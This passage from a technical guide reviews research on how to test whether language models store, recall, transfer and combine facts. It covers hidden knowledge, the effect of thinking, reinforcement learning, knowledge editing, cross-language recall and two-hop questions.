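Another way to look for unrecalled facts is to examine the numbers a network computes while it processes an answer. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, compared how well these internal numbers and the model's output separate right answers from wrong ones. For each question, they collected right and wrong answers and formed every pair of one right and one wrong answer. A method of scoring answers gets the grade

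K = pairs in which the right answer scores higher / all pairs

If K is 1, the method ranks every right answer above every wrong one. The researchers compared three main ways of scoring an answer:

- the probability that the model writes it in response to the question;
- the probability that the model calls it correct when asked to judge it;
- the output of a small classifier, trained to predict from the internal numbers whether an answer is right.

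One question was which company makes the Volvo B58, which is a bus. B58 is also the name of a BMW engine. These are the scores for Gemma 2, a Google model with nine billion parameters:

| Answer | Correct | Model writes it | Model calls it correct | Classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
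| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| K | | 3/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

The full study used about 1,700 questions on four relations: spouse, manufacturer, record label and author. The researchers sampled 1,000 answers per question from each of three open models with seven to nine billion parameters, and added the answer from the key if the model had not produced it. For every model and relation, the classifier had a higher average K than any method based on the output. The average relative advantage was 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama 3 to 57% for Gemma 2.

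For 9% of the questions, the classifier ranked the right answer above all the wrong ones even though the model never wrote it in 1,000 tries. Gekhman and colleagues call this hidden knowledge. The share was 7.2% under stricter conditions, which also ruled out other forms of the right answer and required the model to assign the answer key's answer a probability below 1%.

The classifier may have learned something in its own training that the model did not contain, but it cannot have learned the particular answers, because the researchers trained it on 2,000 other questions and removed overlaps. They also chose relations with so many possible answers that guessing rarely works. Increasing the training questions from 1,000 to 2,000 made little difference, whereas a classifier that was memorising useful facts should have kept improving.

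But the training questions covered the same four relations as the test, so the classifier could have learned general signs of a good answer, such as that "BMW engines" is not a company, or that a name belongs to a real author and not one the model made up. It could then rank the right answer first without using any connection between that answer and the question. A tester can check for this by including correct answers to other questions about the same relation among the candidates. If the classifier ranks another book's author as highly as the correct author, it has found a plausible author but not a stored fact.

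The second scoring method is less open to this objection because it involves no classifier. For every model and relation, asking the model to judge an answer separated right answers from wrong ones better than measuring how likely the model was to write it. As with reverse questions on WikiProfile, the models could recognise answers that they were unlikely to produce.

Recognizing the right answer does not help much if the model never generates it. Using the classifier to choose among the 1,000 sampled answers raised average accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%. Accuracy would have reached 32.0% if the sample had always included the right answer.

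### Why thinking helps with simple facts

*Inside-Out* used models without thinking. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman and colleagues tested whether thinking lets a model recall answers it otherwise couldn't or just makes likely answers more likely. They drew up to 100 answers per question from three models and counted the questions with at least one right answer. This measure is called pass@k, where k is the number of answers drawn per question. Thinking raised pass@k for every model and test. The benefit was often larger with many answers than with one, and thinking nearly doubled the score of the open model Qwen3-32B on *SimpleQA Verified*.

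If thinking helped by breaking questions into steps, it should help most with multi-step questions. The researchers found no sign of this, but only about a tenth of the questions in *SimpleQA Verified* were multi-step, too few to rule out a difference.

Part of the benefit of thinking comes from the extra computation. The gain from replacing Gemini 2.5 Flash's thinking with a repeated "Let me think." might have had another cause, such as thinking mode itself, so the researchers also tried writing the sentence only once. The repeated version did better in the same mode, which leaves its length as the explanation. On *SimpleQA Verified*, more filler helped up to about 2,000 tokens and then became less useful, and no amount of it matched real thinking.

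The rest of the benefit comes largely from related facts that the model writes down while thinking. To test this, the researchers extracted the facts from the model's thinking and removed any that revealed the answer. They then turned thinking off and put the remaining facts before the question. The model did considerably better with these facts than with meaningless text of similar length. For example, it could not name the tenth king of Nepal without thinking, but it could when given the list of the other kings it had written earlier.

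A list of kings helps the model recall the answer, but it also narrows the choice, as the category names did in Tulving and Pearlstone's experiment. The experiment with extracted facts cannot fully separate these two effects. However, the model generated the whole list, so every part of the answer came from its own parameters.

This kind of recall can also lead the model to a wrong answer. Gekhman and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash use a search engine to check each fact in its own earlier thinking. On *SimpleQA Verified*, the final answer was right 41.4% of the time when all the checked facts were true and 26.4% of the time when at least one was false. Hard questions could cause both false facts and wrong answers, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question. They still found that attempts with false facts were more likely to end in wrong answers. Keeping only attempts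 that contained facts, all of them true, would have raised accuracy from 27.9% to 31.3%.

Thinking might also raise pass@k just by making the answers more varied, since a model that gives more names is more likely to include the right one. Calderon and colleagues checked for this using eight answers per question. With thinking on, models trained to think had more questions with at least one right answer, but also more that they got right nearly every time, which more variety alone would not explain. Consistency fell for most of the Gemma 3 models, which had no such training and were only prompted to work step by step. A step-by-step prompt meant to bring out a stored fact may therefore make recall more reliable in some models but produce more lucky guesses in others.

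Models trained to think do not always think in the way that best helps them recall facts. Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, tested four of them on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and Natural Questions, a set of questions from real Google searches. GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model, answered 45.2% of the TriviaQA questions correctly with its thinking left empty and 60.1% with normal thinking. Adding "think step-by-step" to the prompt raised this to 61.2%. Across all four models and both tests, the instruction raised scores by an average of 0.8 points, while on mathematics problems it lowered the scores of three of the four models. The gain in recall is small, but the instruction is easy for a tester to try.

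### Rewarding right answers

Reinforcement learning can change a model's recall more than a prompt can. Ma and Hewitt rewarded GPT-OSS-20B for right answers to TriviaQA questions and then tested it on others. The share of answers that exactly matched the key rose from 36.5% to 63.6%. A looser measure, which first extracts the answer from the model's output, rose only from 60.1% to 70.0%, so much of the gain in exact matches came from learning to answer in the expected form.

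By the looser measure, the trained model also gained 4.2 points on Natural Questions, but its 0.6-point gain on SimpleQA was not statistically significant. Its thinking was slightly longer than before training but not visibly better. On questions that only the trained model got right, it often just reached the right answer sooner.

*Beyond Reasoning* (May 2026) reports larger gains with thinking off. The experiment used three open models with seven or eight billion parameters. During training, the model writes several answers to each question, and another model gives each one a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The training then makes answers with above-average rewards more probable and the others less probable. For Llama 3.1, the results were:

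| Test | Before training | After ordinary training on right answers | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 63.5% | 62.4% | 69.9% |
| Natural Questions | 30.2% | 29.5% | 46.4% |
| PopQA | 23.5% | 29.5% | 31.4% |
| SimpleQA | 5.4% | 5.4% | 4.7% |

A Qwen model with 72 billion parameters gained 15 points on Natural Questions, so the effect is not limited to small models.

The training could have taught the models new facts, so the researchers removed every test question about a fact that also appeared in the training questions. But training on other facts can still teach a model what kind of answer a test expects, or which answers are common. Zhong and colleagues' trained prompts reached 19.9% this way on a network that contained no facts. The gains were largest on Natural Questions, which consists of search queries rather than questions written for a test, so the models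 may have had more to learn there about what counts as an answer.

To see where the gains came from, the researchers took the Natural Questions items that each model had failed before reinforcement learning and sampled 128 answers to each from the untrained model. Reinforcement learning made the right answer the model's first choice for about 52% of the questions where 9 to 16 of the samples were right, and for about 84% of those where at least 65 were right. The trained models' first one or two answers included the right one about as often as the untrained models' first 16 or 32 did. With 256 answers per question, the difference nearly disappeared.

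This pattern suggests that the training mostly promoted answers the models could already produce. It does not prove that all of those answers were stored facts, because 256 tries give a model many chances to guess correctly. A model that learned to prefer common answers would also promote answers it already gave occasionally.

Even when none of the 128 answers was right, reinforcement learning made the right answer the model's first choice 6% to 13% of the time. The model may already have been able to give these answers, but only rarely, since an answer with a probability of 1% has a 28% chance of not appearing in 128 tries. Questions with no right answers in 128 tries made up about 18% of the training data, but training on these alone produced about 83% of the full gain.

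The lack of improvement on SimpleQA fits either explanation. A model that almost never produces the right answer gets almost no rewards to learn from, and the answers to such obscure questions are also hard to guess.

To tell whether a model stored a particular fact, a tester should therefore compare its answers before and after training. Suppose a model names Lucca as some composer's birthplace in 12 of 128 tries before training, and Lucca becomes its top answer after training on unrelated facts. If it hardly ever names Lucca for other Italian composers, before or after training, it had probably stored the fact. If it now names Lucca for many of them, the training has only made Lucca its default guess.

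## Checking whether a fact carries over to other kinds of question

A chat model that can complete "Dante was born in" and also answer "In which city was Dante born?" may have learned the city from biographies and applied it to the question. Or its training text may have included the question and its answer, perhaps from a quiz website. The training text of a commercial model is too large for anyone to rule out that it contains the question in some rewording or translation. Testing a finished model on both kinds of question therefore does not show that the fact carried over from one to the other, even if the model answers both correctly.

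Experimenters can avoid this problem by training a model on invented facts, because they then know every training sentence that states each fact. They can also use open models whose developers saved copies, called checkpoints, at intervals during training. Comparing the checkpoints shows when the model became able to answer each kind of question about a fact.

### Invented biographies

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, invented 100,000 people and gave each a birth date, birth city, university, main subject of study, employer and place of work. They trained a small left-to-right model (124 million parameters) from scratch on six-sentence biographies of everyone, then trained it further on questions and answers about half of the people and tested it on the other half. The further training taught the model the form of the questions but could not reveal the answers about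 the other half, because Allen-Zhu and Li had chosen each person's details at random.

The results depended on how much the biographies varied:

| Biographies of each person | Correct answers about the other half |
|---|---|
| One | 9.7% |
| Five, worded differently, with the facts in the same order | 41% |
| Five, worded identically, with the sentences shuffled | 70% |
| Five, worded differently and shuffled | 96.6% |

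The model trained on one biography per person had memorised the text almost perfectly but answered few questions correctly. Most of its right answers were birth dates, which always came straight after the name. A model with 682 million parameters also failed after seeing each biography 1,350 times, so size and repetition did not help.

To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li trained a simple classifier to predict each person's details from the network's internal numbers at several points in the biography. When the model had been trained on one biography per person, the classifier could rarely identify the employer until the word just before it. When the model had been trained on five varied and shuffled biographies per person, the classifier identified nearly every detail at the first point, before the text had given any of them. The first model had apparently linked the employer to the preceding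 details, such as birth date and university, while the second had linked it to the person's name. A question that gives only the name lacks the cues the first model needs.

That model had encoded the facts but could not retrieve them, and training on questions came too late to help. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed questions about half of the people into the original training, accuracy on questions about the other half reached 86.6%, even with only one biography per person. Varying the biographies of only some people also improved answers about the rest, much as training on unrelated facts helped Jang and colleagues' small models.

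Facts about famous people appear on the web in many wordings and orders, so a commercial model will rarely have this problem with them. The risk is greater for a company that trains a model further on a single copy of its staff handbook. If the company tests the model by having it complete sentences from the handbook, the model may score nearly perfectly and still be unable to answer employees' questions.

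### Recalling a fact without being able to use it

In a second paper from the same series, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) started with models that could already recall birth dates and subjects of study almost perfectly. They then trained them on questions that required a small operation on one of these facts, such as whether someone was born in an even-numbered month. For other questions, they gave each of 100 subjects of study an arbitrary "luckiness" score from 0 to 99, and the model had to compare two people's subjects. Some models learned to answer at once, and others also practised stating the relevant fact first ("October; September. No."). These are the results after training on 50,000 people:

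| Question | Guessing | Answering at once | Stating the facts first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was this person born in an even month? | 50.0% | 95.3% | 99.5% |
| Was this person born later in the year than that one? | 54.2% | 85.6% | 99.0% |
| Did this person study a luckier subject than that one? | 50.5% | 53.9% | 99.6% |
| How much luckier was the subject? | 1.0% | 1.1% | 98.4% |

Even the first task was hard for the model to learn without stating the month. After training on 10,000 people, it was right only 75.9% of the time, although it just had to sort 12 months into two groups.

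The models in the last column practised both ways of answering. They scored 99.6% when they wrote the subjects down first, so they had learned which subjects were luckier, but they scored 55.0% when they had to answer at once. They could recall the subjects and knew the ranking, but could not use the two together without writing the subjects down.

GPT-4 had similar trouble in 2023. It gave the correct birth dates for people in the test 99% of the time, but when asked directly which of two people born between 1900 and 1950 was older, it was right only 71.1% of the time. In the errors that Allen-Zhu and Li show, GPT-4 answered correctly when it wrote out the dates first. A current model with thinking on normally writes out such facts unprompted, so the result matters mainly for tests with thinking off and products that turn it off to save time.

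### Lenient and strict marks

O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, taught invented facts to finished models instead of training new ones from scratch. They used Qwen3 models with four and eight billion parameters and turned thinking off. One fact was that a metal called Zorvathine melts when it is cooled below −10 °C. They asked five types of question about each fact:

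| Type | Question | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | How does Zorvathine change phase? | It melts below −10 °C |
| Paraphrase | What happens to it below −10 °C? | It melts |
| Application | How would you make solid Zorvathine liquid? | Cool it below −10 °C |
| Composition | Could a Zorvathine container hold liquid nitrogen? | No, the cold would melt it |
| Counterfactual | How does it respond to cooling, unlike an ordinary metal? | It melts |

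A second language model marked every answer twice. The strict mark requires the conclusion the question asks for, while the lenient mark also accepts an answer that only states the relevant fact. If the tested model answers the liquid nitrogen question by saying only that Zorvathine melts below −10 °C, it passes the lenient mark and fails the strict one. The lenient score minus the strict score shows how often the model produces the fact but does not use it. This difference should be reported with both scores, because a model that gets everything wrong has a difference of zero.

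One group of models trained on the same statement repeated in two formats. Another trained on 24 varied examples per fact, including rewordings, questions with answers, and consequences of the fact. The gap was 26 to 28 percentage points after repeated statements and 3 to 4 points after varied examples. It was about the same for both model sizes and for two training methods, one that adjusts all the parameters and one that adds a small set of new ones.

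The varied examples included some consequences of the fact, so the models might have learned the kind of conclusion being tested. O'Neill and colleagues checked this by training on 24 examples, each either a restatement of the fact or a question with the fact as its answer. The gap still fell from 27.4 to 5.4 points, so most of the benefit came from varied wording. Eight times as much training on the repeated statement did not consistently improve answers to application, composition or counterfactual questions.

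The kind of training also affected how long the model retained facts. After the smaller model had learned 20 facts one after another, it got 1% of the questions about the first 19 right by the strict mark if all the training had used repeated statements, and 46% if it had all used varied examples. In a further experiment, retention depended on how the model had learned the later facts, not on how it had learned the fact being tested. Many lost facts left a trace. When the model could no longer use a fact to answer any question, the log probability of the statement still kept a median of 69% of its original rise. About two thirds of the wrong answers contained material from a fact learned later.

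These results may not fully apply to ordinary facts, because most of the invented facts contradicted what the models had already learned. Repeated statements also changed the parameters more than varied examples did, which could explain part of the forgetting.

### When a fact becomes available in each format

The experiments so far used small models or invented facts. Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026), in *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, looked for the same lack of transfer in the ordinary training of OLMo 3, a family of open models with public checkpoints. They took 230 facts from five relations: capitals, official languages, the countries of landmarks, company headquarters and the instruments that musicians play. They asked about each fact in six formats, with ten wordings per format:

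- **Completion:** continue "The capital city of France is".
- **Fill in the blank:** supply the missing word, following an instruction to do so.
- **Open question:** "What is the capital city of France?"
- **Multiple choice:** pick the right answer from four.
- **Negative multiple choice:** pick the wrong answer from two.
- **Verification:** say whether a statement is true or false.

If all six formats drew on one shared store of facts, a fact that the model could produce in one format should also be available in any other format it had learned to handle. Elhelo and colleagues call this co-emergence. For a fact f and a format t, it requires that

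step(f, t) ≤ max(first step for f in any other format, first step for t)

Here, step(f, t) is the first checkpoint at which the model reliably gets the fact right in that format. "Reliably" means that the average probability of the right answer's first token, adjusted for guessing, is above 0.6. The adjustment is (p − c) / (1 − c), where c is the chance of guessing correctly, so the unadjusted average must be above 0.6 for an open question, 0.7 with four options and 0.8 with two. The first step for a format is the checkpoint at which the model reliably gets at least 25% of the facts right in it.

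Suppose a model can first answer an open question about France's capital at checkpoint 10 and can first handle multiple-choice questions at checkpoint 14. If the fact carries over, the model should be able to pick Paris from a list by checkpoint 14. If it can't do this until checkpoint 15, that combination of fact and format fails the test.

The 7-billion-parameter version failed on 47.9% of 1,031 pairs, and the 32-billion-parameter version failed on 50.3% of 1,074. Raising or lowering the 0.6 threshold by 0.2 hardly changed the smaller model's failure rate (49.2% and 50.9%). The larger model's failure rate fell to 33.5% with the higher threshold, which also left fewer pairs to test.

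This does not mean that the finished models know half of their facts in only one format, because a pair fails whether the model learns the fact one checkpoint late or never learns it. The 25% rule also counts a format as learned when the model may still get most facts wrong in it. Completion, the format with the most failures, has many acceptable continuations, so "Paris" can have a low probability because the model gives a higher one to "one of" or "known for".

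In a separate analysis of the finished seven-billion-parameter model, Elhelo and colleagues divided the variation in the log probabilities of right answers among four sources. Differences between facts accounted for 35%, formats for 3%, and wordings for 39%. The remaining 23% came from particular combinations of fact and format. For example, a model might do better on France in open questions than in verification, but do the reverse for Peru.

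Both analyses are compatible with the model keeping its facts in a single store, some more weakly than others. A weak link between France and Paris might be enough to pick Paris from a list but not to produce it. The researchers had to look inside the network to distinguish this explanation from the possibility that the model stores facts differently for different question formats.

### Parameters that serve one format

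For this, Elhelo and colleagues used four finished models with seven to 27 billion parameters. These networks consist largely of neurons, which each compute a number, and attention heads, which pass information between tokens. For each fact and format, a training procedure searched for a small set of these components that met three conditions:

1. Switching the set off makes the model fail on that fact in that format.
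2. The set carries enough information to restore the answer. The researchers replaced "France" in the question with meaningless letters, then copied in the set's values from a run with the original question.
3. Neither change has much effect on the same fact in other formats, or on other facts in the same format.

The procedure found such sets in every model. In a seven-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model tested on official languages, switching off a set reduced accuracy on its own fact and format by 29% to 89%, depending on the format, and accuracy on the others by at most 8%. Copying the values restored 69% to 102% of the accuracy lost when the country's name was missing. The researchers measured all this with wordings that the search had not used.

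A single store of weak and strong facts would not easily produce this pattern, because damage to the store should affect every format. But some of the sets could be connections between a shared copy of a fact and one kind of answer, rather than complete copies of the fact. Elhelo and colleagues also do not exclude the possibility that the model has several interchangeable copies of a fact. They tested only facts that fit a triple and that the model already got right in every format, so the results may not hold for obscure facts or for knowledge such as how to bake bread.

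They then repeated the removals while letting the models think first. For Gemma 2 with nine billion parameters, tested on the countries of landmarks, the losses were:

| What the researchers switched off | Loss when answering at once | Loss with thinking |
|---|---|---|
| The set for the format being tested | 20% to 72% | 12% to 30% |
| The most damaging set for another format | at most 8% | 11% to 31% |

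Thinking offset much of the damage to a format's own set but made the model more vulnerable to damage elsewhere. We would expect this if the model often writes the fact down in another form before answering, which would help explain why thinking aids recall even on one-step questions. However, longer answers give any damage more chances to cause a mistake, and picking the most damaging set for each fact exaggerates the losses in the second row, especially if results with thinking vary more.

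Howe and Wingate (2026), in *Language models struggle with compartmentalization*, found that a model can become worse at recalling facts in one format when its training also includes them in another. They trained models with 35 million parameters on facts about 15,000 invented people, a number chosen to strain the models' capacity. A model trained only on biographies could complete 83.8% of the facts in that format. When the training also included questions and answers about the same people, the figure fell to 18.8%, although the model answered nearly all the questions. If it had stored each fact once for both formats, the questions should have helped with the biographies. Larger models have more capacity, so they may not face this tradeoff.

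### Changing a fact and checking the consequences

Knowledge editing changes a few of a trained model's parameters so that the model gives a new answer about one fact. Researchers can also use it to test whether a model can apply a fact, because they can invent the new fact and be confident that the model has not memorised its consequences.

Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, introduced a test of this kind, RippleEdits. One of their examples gives the musician Prince an invented brother, Nicholas Carminowe. The test then checks three kinds of consequence, whether the edit also works under another name for Prince, and two kinds of fact that should stay the same. The last two columns give results from *SUIT* (2025) for two newer editing methods, AlphaEdit and SUIT, on 100 edits about well-known subjects:

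| What the test checks | Example | AlphaEdit | SUIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical consequences | Nicholas's brother is Prince | 21.0% | 25.7% |
| Facts about the new object | The profession of Prince's brother | 48.2% | 49.7% |
| Facts that lead to the subject | The brother of the founder of Paisley Park Records | 0% | 0% |
| Other names for the subject | The brother of Prince Rogers Nelson | 100% | 100% |
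| Other right answers | Tyka Nelson is still Prince's sister | 100% | 100% |
| Other relations | Prince's mother is unchanged | 59.7% | 50.0% |

AlphaEdit averages 54.8% over all six rows but only 23.1% over the first three, the ones that test consequences. A single average for RippleEdits can therefore make an edit look much more useful than it is.

Cohen and colleagues found average scores of 38% to 66% for earlier editing methods. They compared these with putting the new fact in the prompt, after the words "Imagine that". For LLaMA, a seven-billion-parameter model from Meta, the prompting method scored 29 points higher than ROME, an editing method. *On Scope Classification and Current Knowledge-Editing Benchmarks* (2026) reports a similar advantage on a newer model, Qwen2.5-7B. Supplying the fact as retrieved text scored 43.8%, while three methods that edit or add parameters scored 14%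 to 17%.

The model can thus work out many consequences when the fact is in the prompt, so the failures come from the edit. If different kinds of question depend partly on different parameters, an edit that changes the answer to one kind could easily fail on others. When an edit fails, the model often doesn't give the original answer either. In a sample of 200 failures after ROME edits to LLaMA, it gave the original answer in only 20.5% of cases, no real answer ("unknown") in 45%, and a wrong or unrelated answer in the rest. Failure after an edit is therefore weak evidence about how well a model applies facts it learned in ordinary training.

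Scores from different studies are also hard to compare. RippleEdits counts only edits that succeeded in changing the fact itself, so each method is tested on a different set of questions. In *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026), the scores covered anywhere from 18 to 99 edits. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used the same dataset but its own scoring. In that study, AlphaEdit made 66.8% of the changes it should have made in GPT-J, an older six-billion-parameter model, but also disrupted 71.2% of the facts that should have stayed the same. Testers should always report the two figures together, because an edit that disrupts everything near the subject may still get some of the consequences right.

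### The same fact in another language

A fact that a model learned in Korean may not be available when the question is in English. Kang and Kim (2025), in *LLMs Are Globally Multilingual Yet Locally Monolingual*, took factual multiple-choice questions written in Chinese, Korean and Arabic, many of them about local matters, and translated them into English by machine:

| Model | Chinese / English | Korean / English | Arabic / English |
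|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 71.7% / 61.2% | 78.1% / 67.6% | 83.8% / 77.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 57.7% / 52.8% | 69.6% / 62.1% | 79.9% / 74.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 63.9% / 59.1% | 65.5% / 62.8% | 71.4% / 75.5% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 60.5% / 54.5% | 63.6% / 60.3% | 61.6% / 66.5% |

The models did better in the original language than in English in every case except Llama and Mistral in Arabic. Some of the difference may come from the translation, which can garble a name or lose a distinction the question depends on. Telling Gemini to think in the original language raised its scores on the English questions by 1.2 to 3.1 points, so some of the missing facts were probably stored but hard to recall when the question was in English.

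These models date from 2024 and early 2025. In a review of related work, Howe and Wingate cite a 2025 test called ECLeKTic, in which leading models that answered without a thinking step consistently failed to recall facts in one language if Wikipedia covered them only in another. A tester whose users write in several languages should therefore ask about the same facts in each language and have a speaker of that language check the translations.

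### Which formats to include

An open question should be the core of the test, because it is close to what users ask and the model has to produce the answer itself. The other formats depend on what the tester wants to claim:

| Claim | Format to add | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| The model has stored the fact | Completion of a passage like the one it learned from | Success may depend on cues that users will not supply |
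| It can check a statement | Verification, with one true and one false version of each fact | A model that always agrees gets half of them right |
| It can use the fact | Application questions with lenient and strict marks | The model may lack another fact that the question needs |
| It can find the subject | A reverse question | More than one answer may be right |
| The fact works across languages | The same open question in each language | Translation errors can look like missing facts |

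The tester should run application questions both with and without thinking and record which facts the model gets right in each format, not just the totals.

Multiple choice is easy to mark but weak evidence by itself. With four options, random guessing gets a quarter of the questions right on average, and guessing after ruling out two wrong options gets half. The options also include the answer, so the model only has to recognise it.

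The OLMo checkpoints show a similar pattern. Facts that first became available in one of the two multiple-choice formats were available on time in the other formats, apart from verification, in only 3% to 42% of cases. For facts that appeared first in completions, blanks or open questions, the range was 40% to 90%. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the model learned multiple choice later than those three formats. A fact that appeared first in multiple choice usually had to appear in the other format at the same checkpoint to count as on time.

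A wrong choice can be more informative than a right one, since a model that cannot pick Florence from four cities when asked about Dante probably has at most a weak association between the two. But the tester should first check that the model can handle multiple-choice questions, using facts it reliably gives in answer to open questions.

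## Testing whether a model can combine two facts

Naming the river that flows through Dante's birthplace is a two-hop question, meaning one that needs two facts joined in a chain. Florence is its bridge, the item that the two facts share. To test whether a model can combine the facts, a tester asks three questions:

1. In which city was Dante born? (Florence)
2. Which river flows through Florence? (The Arno)
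3. Which river flows through the city where Dante was born? (The Arno)

The model must answer the first two questions correctly before a wrong answer to the third, which combines them, counts as evidence that it failed to combine the facts. Otherwise, it may just lack one of the facts.

### The compositionality gap

Ofir Press and colleagues turned this rule into a measure in 2022 and called it the compositionality gap:

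gap = (both single facts right, joined answer wrong) / (both single facts right)

*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) gives counts small enough to check by hand, for three small models and 20 pairs of facts:

| Model | First fact right | Second fact right | Joined question right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 20 | 20 | 12 | 8/20 = 40% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 20 | 20 | 11 | 9/20 = 45% |
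| Llama-3.2-1B | 19 | 20 | 12 | 7/19 = 37% or 8/19 = 42% |

Llama's gap depends on whether it got the joined question right for the pair whose first fact it missed. The totals do not show this, so testers should keep the results for each question. The gap also depends on wording. With a second version of the joined questions, Qwen got 14 right and its gap fell to 30%. Because the sample is very small, the 95% confidence interval for a gap of 40% runs from about 22% to 61%, and the table does not show which model is best at combining facts. A typical mistake was to give the bridge as the answer, such as "Denmark" when asked for the capital of Hamlet's country.

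Some researchers word the definition differently. Read literally, the definition in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) divides by all the questions, not just those where the model gets both single facts right. If a model knows both facts for only 20 of 100 questions and fails to combine them in 10 of those, its gap is 50% when divided by the 20 questions and 10% when divided by all 100. Dividing by all the questions makes a model look better at combining facts because it knows fewer of them.

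Press and colleagues tested GPT-3 models of different sizes on questions about celebrities and encyclopedic facts. Larger models did better on both single and joined questions, but the gap did not shrink. For example, if a larger model knows both facts for 50 of 100 questions instead of 20, and joins them for 30 instead of 12, its joined score rises from 12% to 30%, but it still fails on 40% of the questions for which it knows both facts. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) also found a gap in newer models, including Llama 3.

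### Right answers that bypass the bridge

A model can answer a question that joins two facts without combining them. Asked for the spouse of the performer of "Imagine", a model should identify John Lennon and then recall that his spouse was Yoko Ono. But many texts about the song also mention Ono, so the model may link the song directly to her. It may also have seen the question and its answer on a quiz website.

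Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, screened 82,020 two-hop questions for such shortcuts by deleting part of each one. They dropped a question if the model could still answer it without the song ("The spouse of the performer is") or without the first relation ("The spouse of Imagine is"). This removed 10% to 14% of the questions, depending on the model.

The removed questions can account for a large part of a model's score, since the model could answer each of them from a fragment of the question. If a model got 30% of all the questions right, including the 14% that were removed, its score on the rest would be (30 − 14) / (100 − 14), or about 19%.

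The filter makes mistakes in both directions. "The spouse of Imagine is" still points to John Lennon, so a model might answer it through the bridge. The filter also misses joined facts that the model memorised whole, such as "the singer of 'Imagine' married Yoko Ono". If the training text is open, a tester can search it for passages that mention both the first and last items, but this is difficult at the scale of a modern model's training. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, conclude from earlier research that memorised answers explain most, but not all, of models' success in answering two-hop questions immediately.

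### Looking for the bridge inside the network

Another approach is to check whether the network recalls the bridge before it answers. In *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024) tested three sizes of Llama 2 this way, using 45,595 prompts such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is". "Latently" means without writing any steps.

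A language model processes text in a series of layers, and researchers can convert the numbers at any layer into token probabilities as if it were the last one. Yang and colleagues used this method to compare the probability of "Stevie", for Stevie Wonder, at the end of "the singer of 'Superstition'" and at the end of "the singer of 'Thriller'". At the layer where the effect was clearest, the right song gave the higher probability 71% of the time in the smallest model and 78% in the largest, compared with 50% expected by chance.

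They then tested whether the model uses the bridge. They adjusted its internal numbers slightly to make "Stevie" more probable, and checked whether its predictions for the mother's name moved closer to those for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is named". This happened 64% of the time in the smallest model and 61% in the largest. The largest model was better at recalling the bridge but no better at using it, which could be why the gap did not shrink with size in GPT-3.

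Both tests count even a slight change in the right direction, and neither requires the final answer to be correct. They show that a route through the bridge exists, but not how often it determines the answer. The results also varied by question type. When the question asked for the president of a country identified by its anthem, the second test succeeded more than 80% of the time in all three models.

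### Teaching a model two invented facts

Using invented facts rules out shortcuts from a model's original training. Balesni and colleagues invented 693 pairs of facts, such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing" (a fictional city). They fine-tuned four models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3 with eight billion parameters, on the individual facts, each worded 30 ways. For 450 pairs, the training also included a question combining the two facts ("In which city was Russ's spouse born?"), answered both directly and step by step, so that the models could learn the task. They then tested the models on the combined questions for the other 243 pairs.

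All four models learned the single facts and could usually combine them when they wrote out the steps. When they had to answer immediately, they did no better than chance. In the two models whose probabilities the researchers could inspect, the right answers were about as unlikely as answers taken at random from other questions.

Llama 3 did answer some joined questions immediately if both facts of each pair had appeared in the same training document. Balesni and colleagues suggest that this training linked Russ directly to Showing. If so, the experiment produced the same kind of shortcut that testers try to exclude when they use real facts.

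In a further experiment, only the first fact in each pair was invented. For example, Llama 3 learned that Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language is Scala, and was then asked who created her favourite language. It recalled over 99% of the invented facts and about 65% of the real ones, and immediately gave the correct answer to about 20% of the questions that joined them. It could hardly have guessed these answers or found a shortcut, so it must have combined the facts. But it did so for only about 31% (20 / 65) of the pairs for which it recalled both facts, so the gap is about 69%.

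Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, found that Llama 3 8B combined 51% of pairs of real facts, but only 17% in a repeat of the half-invented test. The two tests used different questions, so the gap does not measure the effect of shortcuts alone. Part of it probably comes from fine-tuning, which may store facts in a form that is harder to use.

### Current models, with and without thinking

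Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, avoided both problems by using real facts that people have little reason to mention together. One question asks which element's atomic number equals the age at which Nikola Tesla died. Tesla died at 86, and the element is radon. The questions have so many possible answers that always giving the most common one would score under 5%. The models had to answer at once:

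| Model | Two facts | Three facts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

No model did much better than chance with four facts. The scores for Claude and Gemini come from prompts with the numbers from 1 to 300 added after the question as filler, which raised the scores. Without this filler, Claude Opus 4 got 17% of the two-fact questions right and Gemini 3 Pro got 46%.

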